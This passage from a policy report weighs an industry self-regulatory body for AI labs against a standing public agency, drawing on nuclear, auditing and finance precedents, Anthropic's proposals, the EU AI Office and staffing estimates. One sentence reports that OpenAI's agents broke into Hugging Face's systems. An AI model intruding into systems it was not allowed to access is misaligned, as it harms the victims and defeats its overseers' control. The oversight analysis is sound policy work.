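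One explanation is that membership protected careless firms from pressure to improve, because outsiders found it harder to tell them apart from careful firms displaying the same badge. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three related problems. Poor performers may join to hide (adverse selection), members may stop trying once nobody checks (moral hazard), and firms may benefit from the industry's better name without contributing to it (free riding).

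The chemical industry had tightened the programme by 2002, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The results for 1987 to 1996 therefore apply to self-regulation without outside checks, and the present programme may do better.

Trade associations also lobby for their members. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined how this affected offshore drilling, where the American Petroleum Institute (API) both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards. Industry officials told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet. The Interior Department then adopted many of them as federal regulations. SAFA's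 standards could have a similar influence if they became the basis for later law, which is a good reason to keep SAFA out of its members' lobbying.

### Auditors

From 1977, each American accounting firm that audited public companies had a competitor review its internal quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of people from outside the profession, oversaw the programme, and the SEC had authority over the whole field. On paper this was stronger than Responsible Care, because it had outside checks, independent overseers and a federal regulator.

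The checks were narrower than they sound. Reviewers concentrated on a firm's procedures, and a separate committee dealt with alleged audit failures that had gone to court. The few largest firms also took turns reviewing one another. The accountants paid for the oversight board too, and in 2000 their professional body refused to fund special reviews, requested by the SEC, of whether auditors were independent enough of their clients.

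Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and inflated its profits, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. About a month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest peer review, carried out by Deloitte & Touche. WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud in June 2002. The next month, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors of public companies.

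The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is legally a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. No more than two of its five members may be accountants. Auditors of public companies must register with it, and it inspects the largest firms every year. Listed companies pay for it through compulsory fees, so auditors can no longer withhold money from an inquiry they dislike.

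The Cato Institute (2003), a libertarian think tank, criticized Congress for answering failed regulation with more regulation, and pointed out that the SEC and prosecutors had failed too. The criticism is fair, and it makes the auditors' case more useful for AI, because the SEC was a public backstop throughout the years of peer review but did not make the reviews much tougher.

### Why members prefer light enforcement

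*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents an economic model of a body like FINRA. In the model, brokers look after customers' money and could cheat them. A self-regulatory organisation decides how often to investigate brokers and how to punish those it catches, and the brokers then compete for customers under these rules. The model assumes that the organisation does whatever is best for its members.

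Lighter enforcement raises the fee for every broker, even if nobody ever cheats, and competition does not bring it back down. As a simplified example, suppose a broker could steal $100, but would have to return the money and forfeit his fee if caught. If investigators check 80% of accounts, a fee of $25 is just enough to keep him honest, because stealing would leave him with $125 one time in five and nothing the rest of the time, which also averages $25. If investigators check only half of the accounts, the fee has to rise to $100. Customers understand this and avoid brokers who charge less, because those brokers would steal from them.

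The members therefore choose fewer investigations than their customers would want. They still keep some, because without any investigations no affordable fee would make a broker trustworthy.

DeMarzo and his colleagues then added a government that cares about customers and can investigate brokers itself. Suppose its investigations cost more than the organisation's. If the organisation checks too few accounts, the government will still find it worthwhile to step in, and the members will lose the benefit of light enforcement. The organisation can avoid this by investigating just often enough that the government has no reason to act. The government then never investigates anyone, but the threat that it could has made the organisation stricter. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports an experiment whose results supported the model's predictions.

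A regulator that rarely intervenes may therefore be doing its job well, so its inactivity is a weak argument for abolishing it. The regulator also has to be competent, because the organisation tightens its enforcement only until the government would no longer choose to investigate. If the government finds investigations slow or expensive, the organisation will be laxer. A poorly equipped CAISI would thus tend to result in a weaker SAFA, even if SAFA did all the testing.

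Customers can take their business away from a dishonest broker, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the lab. An industry body that served only its members would therefore have even less reason to protect these victims than a brokers' body has to protect customers, unless the law made the labs pay for the damage.

In another model, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, 2007) found that an industry body's investigations can replace loss of reputation as a punishment and leave customers worse off. A SAFA certificate might do the same if it reassured buyers who would otherwise have examined a lab's safety record more closely.

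### How the labs compare

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King suggests that successful schemes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. Judging by INPO's history, a scheme is also more likely to succeed when its members depend on one another's reputations and have a great deal to lose if the body excludes them.

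The labs share a reputation to some extent. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe, and AI may be becoming one of them. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. One lab's trouble can also spread to another, as it did in June when the White House followed its action against Anthropic with pressure on OpenAI. But the labs depend on each other's reputations less than nuclear utilities do. Every nuclear utility loses when a country gives up nuclear power for gas or coal, whereas a customer who gives up on one lab's model can buy another lab's. Competitors may even gain, as long as the public blames that lab rather than AI in general.

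Exclusion would do a lab little harm at present. Unlike an expelled broker, a lab that left SAFA could sell the same models the next day. Insurers could change this by charging poorly rated labs more, and banks or federal agencies could do so by refusing to buy from them. INPO's trouble with reactor start-ups suggests that such pressure reaches newcomers late. A start-up can put off deciding whether to join INPO while its reactor is still a design, but an AI developer could release a dangerous model before it needed a large insurer or a bank's business.

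Embarrassment would be the easiest of INPO's lesser penalties for the labs to copy. It would require gathering only a few chief executives, who would probably hate to come last. But INPO spent years on Peach Bottom, and a lab can release several models in that time. The labs' recent joint promises also carry few penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised to build shutdown mechanisms, but that the French group CeSIA objected that the agreement lacked means of enforcement.

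SAFA would also have to decide whom to tell about a bad result. INPO found that confidential reports were franker, but King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs informed outsiders who can investigate individual firms. Nuclear power can have both confidential reports and outside investigation because the NRC also inspects the plants. King and Lenox note that INPO passed its own assessment to the NRC in two cases, and that the NRC then ordered a shutdown in one of them. Secret SAFA results would have the same drawback as the FARO's confidential audits unless a public inspector also examined the labs.

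When Taylor and Wolak wrote, the NRC had about 4,000 staff and a $1 billion budget. It can close a reactor, but critics have often thought it too soft. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government failures, quotes an NRC commissioner who in 1985 accused the commission's majority of "open hostility to the regulatory mission". INPO's record during those years suggests that the regulator behind an industry body need not be excellent as long as it keeps real powers.

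The US government has power over the labs, since it took Fable 5 offline within a day. But in the model of DeMarzo and his colleagues, the threat of government intervention works because an industry body's members can avoid it by enforcing the rules properly. Anthropic had already let outsiders test its safeguards at length when the government intervened in June. If labs expect this to happen again, they have less reason to pay for a strict industry body, because its approval will not protect them.

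The weaknesses of government are also an argument for self-regulation. *Allocating Law-Making Powers* argues that self-regulation becomes more efficient relative to public regulation as politics becomes more populist and polarised, and that inefficient public regulation is more common than inefficient self-regulation. Someone who watched the Fable 5 affair might well agree. But this advantage is only relative, and bad government also makes self-regulation worse, because it weakens the threat of government intervention that keeps members from going easy on themselves.

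### Could a disaster bind the labs together?

A supporter of SAFA could reply that the labs have not yet had an accident like Three Mile Island. The utilities had no INPO before that accident either, and they founded it within nine months afterward. A serious accident with an AI model might likewise convince the labs, including Meta, that any one of them could ruin the rest.

This is possible, but disasters in other industries have led to very different reforms. Bhopal led to a code without outside checks, while auditors lost control of their own inspections after Enron. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010, the commission on the spill wanted the oil industry to set up something like INPO. The commission warned that the industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.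 The industry opened a safety centre the following year, but placed it inside API, the lobby group whose standards the commission had just criticised.

The utilities had other reasons to cooperate when their accident happened. They shared liability, they already had a federal regulator, and price regulation limited how much any of them could earn by taking risks. The labs have none of these, and they compete far more directly. Taylor and Wolak add that banks have less to fear from public anger than utilities do, because governments consider finance essential to the economy. If the economy comes to depend on AI in the same way, the labs, like the banks, will worry less about a collective shutdown.

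The size of the accident would also matter a lot. Three Mile Island frightened every utility, but did little enough harm that the industry could reform afterwards. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by September three labs were planning SAFA. Meta still rejected coordination. A larger accident might change Meta's mind, but it might also do the kind of damage supervision is meant to prevent.

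### The argument from financial crises

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Graham Steele (2026) argues that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele, a former Treasury official, wrote the piece for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

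The 2008 financial crisis supports him on voluntary schemes. From 2004 the SEC supervised the parent companies of the big Wall Street investment banks under a programme they could leave at any time, just as SAFA's members could leave SAFA. By the time the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme in September 2008, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, JPMorgan had taken over Bear Stearns, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Cox concluded that voluntary regulation does not work.

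The same crisis also exposed weaknesses in compulsory public supervision. The New York Federal Reserve could have objected when Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, but did not. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, took excessive risks even though a federal regulator was supposed to prevent it. Taylor and Wolak treat Fannie Mae as a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. By their account, the company found jobs for the friends and relatives of elected officials and paid famous economists for work that played down the danger to taxpayers. A public agency for AI would supervise a handful of very rich companies, and its designers would have to explain how it could resist similar influence.

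## How a standing public agency would work

A public supervisor for AI would have to keep working for decades, through several presidencies and long periods when Congress is busy with something else. A standing agency is built to last that long, with a statute, defined powers, career staff and a continuing budget.

The statute matters most, because ending an agency that Congress created takes another act of Congress, while a new president can abolish an office created by executive order. The US rule that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations came from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

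When the agency's powers are clearly defined, labs know in advance what it may demand or forbid, and judges have a standard for reviewing its decisions. Career staff stay on when an administration leaves, so the people who examined a lab's last model can examine its next one. A continuing budget, perhaps from fees on developers, makes it harder for Congress or the industry to deprive the agency of money after it makes decisions they dislike.

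An agency can have all four features and still be timid, as the NRC's current cutbacks in oversight show.

### What a public agency adds

The clearest advantage of a public agency is that it could compel developers to act. Government examiners work permanently inside large American banks, and they can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its management. In extreme cases they can close it. Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean who specialises in bank supervision, described these powers to CNBC, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, told CNBC that his team has no veto. His testers can find a risk that the developer missed and make sure it knows before release, but the developer decides what to do.

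InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a proposal in which Amodei raises a related worry about voluntary schemes, which is that a single company can endanger the public by breaking its promises. A statute would cover Meta whether or not Meta agreed with it.

A public agency also has to answer to people outside the industry. Before a federal agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, consider public comments and give its reasons. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and Congress can summon the agency's head to explain a decision. SAFA could choose to do some of this, but no law would require it to.

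The need for secret information is another argument for government supervision. A tester who wants to know whether a model would help someone attack a power grid needs to know what attackers can already do, and intelligence agencies keep much of that secret. The June executive order accordingly put the NSA in charge of classified benchmarks. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* warns that no outside party has the expertise to find errors in the process, and suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Outside organisations usually run such centres for the government, so testers with access to secrets would need close ties to the government but wouldn't all have to be civil servants.

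The agency's records may be just as useful. Anthropic's June proposal would forbid private evaluators to copy or keep a lab's confidential information. This protects trade secrets, but an evaluator who moves from one lab to another has to leave the detailed records behind. An agency that received every lab's reports could notice when a weakness in one company's model also affects another's. It could also check that it was treating similar models consistently from one year to the next. Ziegler thinks that some serious risks will appear only under combinations of conditions that testers never tried. A long record of incidents from all the labs would help the agency decide what to try next.

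### The aviation-style agency of June 2026

Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought nobody knew enough about what form AI's dangers would take, and that early rules might create pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. It therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear, largely because Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had found so many software flaws. He now wanted the government to regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, with compulsory tests and the power to block a model. SiliconANGLE (2026) considered this far more aggressive than most other proposals.

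The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would address four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

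Before releasing a more capable model, a lab of that size would test it for the four dangers and publish a summary of the results. Every six months, the lab would publish a report on the risks of all its models, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report would publish a review of it. The lab would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the agency.

The agency could act on any of four violations:

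- The lab had not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The lab or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe that the model's safeguards did not remove.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the lab corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

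The comparison with aviation is loose. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, but Anthropic's framework lets a lab release its model without waiting for approval, unless the agency has grounds to stop it. The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive, because the lab could then release a model that a certification system would hold back.

Anthropic also suggests that Congress could restrain the agency by making it go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies, and by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. The second restriction would give evaluators a great deal of power. If a well-qualified evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not act even if its own experts disagreed. To keep labs from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate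 evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random.

The Fable 5 affair, which began a day after Amodei published his essay, would have gone differently under this system. Officials could have asked for a temporary order based on Amazon's report, but they would have had to defend it in court or let it expire. Labs would gain this protection only if Congress also stopped officials from using export controls instead.

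### The five principles of November 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes rules for training and internal use as well as deployment. The June framework would restrict only what a lab deploys. His new outline goes further because a lab could use a powerful model to build an even more powerful one before any customer had seen it.

Labs would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Licensed private reviewers could check these assessments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how such a rule might develop. At first, a lab would only tell the government about a planned training run. Later, it would submit a "safety case", a structured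 argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant builders prepare. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run, which would put the burden of proof on the lab.

Someone also needs the authority to reject a bad assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not easily game. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy.

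Testing is the easiest of the five principles to hand to private firms, and Amodei would accept either a government agency or testers it licenses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster than a private market built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier labs to test. But only a public authority should decide to stop a company from training, using or releasing its model, so that the company has someone to sue if the decision is wrong and the public knows whom to blame if a dangerous model gets through.

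Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside each lab with nearly the same access as employees. They too could be officials or licensed private staff, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, and he points to bank supervision as a model. Hill was unimpressed by the voluntary version Amodei proposed in September. She said the evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Private evaluators would answer her objection only if an agency could act on their findings.

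The most unusual proposal would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, so that human researchers could study the new model. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A private tester could measure how far a new model had advanced, but a public agency would have to decide whether the wait applied and, as Amodei proposes, whether to extend it. The agency would also need a way to check that the lab was waiting. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks that even the longer wait would let the industry get dangerously close to AI that improves itself without human involvement.

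Amodei's last principle ties a model's permitted capabilities to its safeguards. If a model crossed a capability threshold without adequate safety or security, the authorities could stop its training or deployment. This principle depends most on a permanent agency, because someone would have to keep revising the thresholds and defending each revision against companies that stood to lose money. It is also the least ready. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, points out that Amodei concedes the necessary measures of capability are still in development.

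Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think this problem undermines the whole approach. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports, they argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so a regulator that judges models one by one may do no more than give dangerous work official approval. This is a strong objection to a system that lets a lab proceed whenever tests find nothing wrong, but a weaker one to Belfield's, where uncertainty counts against the lab. It applies at least as much to SAFA, which would rely on the same imperfect tests and have no power to stop a release.

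### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic would benefit from some of these rules. It already does voluntarily much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. A statutory procedure would also make another sudden shutdown less likely, which has mattered more to the company since it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November.

Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using fears about safety to win regulation that protects them from competition and liability. The accusation about liability doesn't fit Amodei's November outline, in which a lab that obeyed every rule could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. He also wants to leave states largely free to pass stricter laws, and both positions would cost Anthropic money.

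Anthropic's lobbying has been less impressive. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but says the company has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei now says he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts it. As a fair test, he suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

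Anthropic is also helping to plan SAFA, although Amodei writes in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Europe's AI Office

The nearest existing equivalent is the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels. The EU's AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, the broad models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, and the Commission does most of this work through the AI Office. New models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce compliance until 2 August 2026.

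The AI Office can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, using the Office's own staff or outside experts. If necessary, the Commission can order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The company could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

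The AI Act, like Anthropic's framework, lets a developer release a model without waiting for approval. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which politicians lead, so it isn't an independent agency.

The AI Office's enforcement powers are only four months old, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know how the office will act when a large lab refuses to cooperate. The Act does show that a legislature can give a public body most of the powers Amodei asked for in June without creating a licensing system.

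### Would it be a "DMV for AI"?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dismisses a federal AI agency as a "DMV for AI". The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driving licences, and Americans associate it with long queues.

Amodei himself gives some evidence for this objection. In the June essay, he complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe, and warns that a surge of drugs discovered with AI would overwhelm the system. He responds that drug regulators assume most candidates will fail, an assumption he expects AI to make outdated, whereas the dangers of frontier AI are new and growing. Someone who distrusts regulators could reply that the drug agencies also had good reasons for each of their tests at first.

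The DMV comparison is weak in one respect, because DMV queues form when millions of people need the same service. In 2024, Belfield expected that only a few companies would be able to carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The pace has since picked up, with Anthropic releasing Fable 5 in June and reaching Fable 5.2 by November. Even so, an agency would probably review only dozens of models a year, and it could skip minor updates. Anthropic's framework requires a new system card only when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has weaker safeguards, so a security fix wouldn't have to wait for paperwork.

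A few difficult models could still overwhelm a small agency, and Congress would have to decide what happens then. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. This prevents a queue, but the requirement has force only if CAISI has enough people and tools to keep up. If the developer had to wait instead, Congress could create a queue by underfunding the agency. A sensible compromise might be a short deadline that the agency could extend once if it gave reasons, much as the SEC can when it reviews a FINRA rule.

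The 60 to 90 day wait is meant to cause delay, so the objection about queues does not apply to it. Customers wouldn't have to wait for the model, because the rule would only stop the lab from using it to improve its successors.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

Hill warns that continuous supervision is expensive and can strengthen large companies, which absorb the cost more easily than smaller competitors. Desai suspects that the big labs want barriers they can define themselves because Chinese companies are beating them with better and cheaper models.

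The usual answer is to exempt small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, as the law often does in finance and insurance, instead of regulating particular models or uses. It argues that a definition based on a model's technical features soon goes out of date, while the company behind the model is easier to identify. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds work in much the same way, and a university or start-up would be well below them.

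Exempting small firms solves most of their problem, but it makes the public less safe because a company with a small budget and a very dangerous model would escape the rules. Such a company becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. That would bring some smaller companies back under the rules, and they would then need help paying. A medium-sized developer just above the threshold would also feel the costs far more than Google, which could discourage the few companies that might compete with the leaders.

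### Who would control the agency

A president could realistically use an AI agency to punish one lab or protect another. In February 2026, after Anthropic objected to the possible use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from selling to the government. Some people saw this as revenge, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*.

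Congress used to deal with such fears by limiting the president's power to fire the heads of certain agencies. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities". The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. A district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

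The Supreme Court ruled for the president on 29 June 2026. The justices held, six to three, that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 decision, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). In passages quoted by the Texas Standard, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who use his power, so that they remain accountable to him and, through him, to the public. The ruling therefore weakens officials' accountability to a statute and a fixed term in order to protect their accountability to the president.

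*Trump v. Slaughter* struck down only the FTC's protection against removal, but FindLaw notes that its reasoning casts doubt on similar protections at many other commissions. Roberts left room for offices that don't exercise executive power, and Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he gave the Federal Reserve as an example. In a separate case, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor the president had tried to fire, keep her job while her lawsuit continues. An AI agency that fined companies and blocked their products would look far more like the FTC than like a central bank, so its designers should assume that the president could fire its leaders at will.

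The ruling has a limited effect on proposals for a public AI regulator. The FAA, Amodei's model, is part of the Department of Transportation, and the regulator in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would belong to the Commerce Department, so neither arrangement depended on protection from removal. An industry body under the SEC would not fully avoid the ruling's effects.

Congress can still limit what a politically appointed head may do. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. These safeguards would have helped Anthropic in June. They work much less well when an agency is lenient with a lab that the president likes, because American courts rarely force an agency to bring a case. Protection against favouritism would have to come from elsewhere, such as published evaluations that exposed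 the agency's inaction, stricter state laws and lawsuits by people the lab had harmed. Amodei's insistence on keeping state law and liability therefore matters to the design, because both would still work if the federal agency failed to act.

Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want the government to build its ability to understand and respond to automated AI research, but without a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Their approach is attractive if the worst risks are several years away. If those risks are closer, the government may have to improvise with its existing powers, as it did with Fable 5.

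### The bills in Congress

No federal bill to create a permanent AI regulator has become law. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts come closest to Amodei's June proposal. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside the labs, is closer to his November outline but is still a draft.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than any of these. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build such systems first.

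Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its current term ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take control of Congress, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. To pass a law, they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying China could otherwise catch up.

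## Whether either body can find and keep the people it needs

An industry body and a public agency would recruit from the same small group of people who can test a frontier model. Most of the organisations that already employ these people are small.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund raised this year's total to about $15 million. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put the budget ratio at about eight to one, apparently without counting the loan. Both ratios imply that UK AISI has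 between $80 million and $90 million a year. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research, innovation policy or other parts of the AI Act and don't examine frontier models.

Estimates of what CAISI needs are close to the British budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the administration's AI Action Plan already assigns it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a House bill to write CAISI into law, expects the figure to be nearer $100 million. A broader House bill would provide $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These estimates may not be independent, since UK AISI is the obvious comparison for all of them.

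Obernolte's bill would give CAISI only $20 million a year. He proposed $100 million in committee, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources also cite House rules, which capped the amount at $20 million.

### The private testers

The labs' existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, needs only a small staff because it doesn't supervise anyone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Experts from the member companies compare their safety practices, and the Forum publishes technical reports on the results. In 2025 members also agreed to warn one another about vulnerabilities and threats. Members and philanthropists have contributed more than $10 million to a fund that pays for outside research.

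Most of the Forum's experts therefore work for its members. That arrangement is sensible for sharing information, but it would not suit a body that had to tell a member that its model was unsafe. If SAFA tests models itself, it will need its own examiners.

METR, a non-profit testing organisation, is closer to what SAFA would need. It had a few dozen staff in 2025 and relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. METR has avoided taking payment from labs for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission because, as the Associated Press points out, a lab can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using it.

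SAFA's candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Hiring such people would strengthen SAFA, but it would not increase the number of experts who can test models, and it could leave the government with fewer. SAFA's hiring could therefore weaken the threat of government intervention that keeps an industry body strict.

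### How many examiners are enough

AI testing bodies look tiny beside established supervisors, but those supervisors mostly deal with many more firms.

| Body | Date | Staff | Firms | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 2024 | About 4,200 | About 3,300 brokers | 1.3 |
| INPO | 2010 | About 400 | 26 nuclear utilities | 15 |
| NRC | About 2012 | About 4,000 | 26 nuclear utilities, plus thousands of smaller licence holders | Up to 150 |
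| UK AISI | 2025–26 | Over 100 technical staff | About 5 frontier labs | Over 20 |

AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing* reports the British figure, which comes from the institute itself. UK AISI has more staff per firm than INPO, but the comparison overstates its advantage, because its people also do research and have no duty to inspect how a lab is run. Staff per firm is also a crude measure, because many brokers have only a handful of employees, while a nuclear utility may run several large plants.

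A supervisor can estimate how many examiners it needs from its workload. As an illustration, if the labs release 30 models a year that need a review, and each review takes 12 examiners six weeks, the reviews take 30 × 12 × 6 = 2,160 person-weeks a year. An examiner works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, so the supervisor would need 2,160 ÷ 44, or about 49 examiners.

Suppose a quarter of the examiners leave each year, which means that they stay for four years on average. Suppose also that the supervisor replaces them immediately, but a new examiner needs six months of training before doing any useful work. The supervisor then loses half a year of one person's work with each departure, or ¼ × ½ = ⅛ of its total capacity. To keep 49 trained examiners at work, it has to employ 49 ÷ ⅞, or 56. If each post also stands empty for three months after a departure, it needs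 about 60 posts.

At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each, 56 examiners would cost $56 million a year. At $250,000 each, they would cost $14 million, nearly all of CAISI's 2026 budget.

The calculation leaves out the staff a supervisor needs to inspect how labs guard their models, investigate incidents, and do the research that keeps its tests from going out of date. It also leaves out lawyers, managers and security staff. And it assumes that releases are spread evenly through the year, though rival labs are unlikely to coordinate them that way. If six models arrived in the same six weeks, reviewing them would take 72 examiners, and a supervisor with 49 trained people could review only four on time.

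Even so, these reviews would need fewer technical staff than UK AISI already has. Either kind of supervisor could therefore plausibly hire enough people, though keeping them looks harder.

### What pay explains

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The top rate on the US government's executive pay scale was about $250,000 in 2025, a quarter of Thomas's benchmark.

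UK AISI pays even less. Its 2025 job advertisements offered senior researchers up to £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. It has still hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evidently, some researchers will accept a large pay cut for a few years if the work seems important and somebody acts on their findings.

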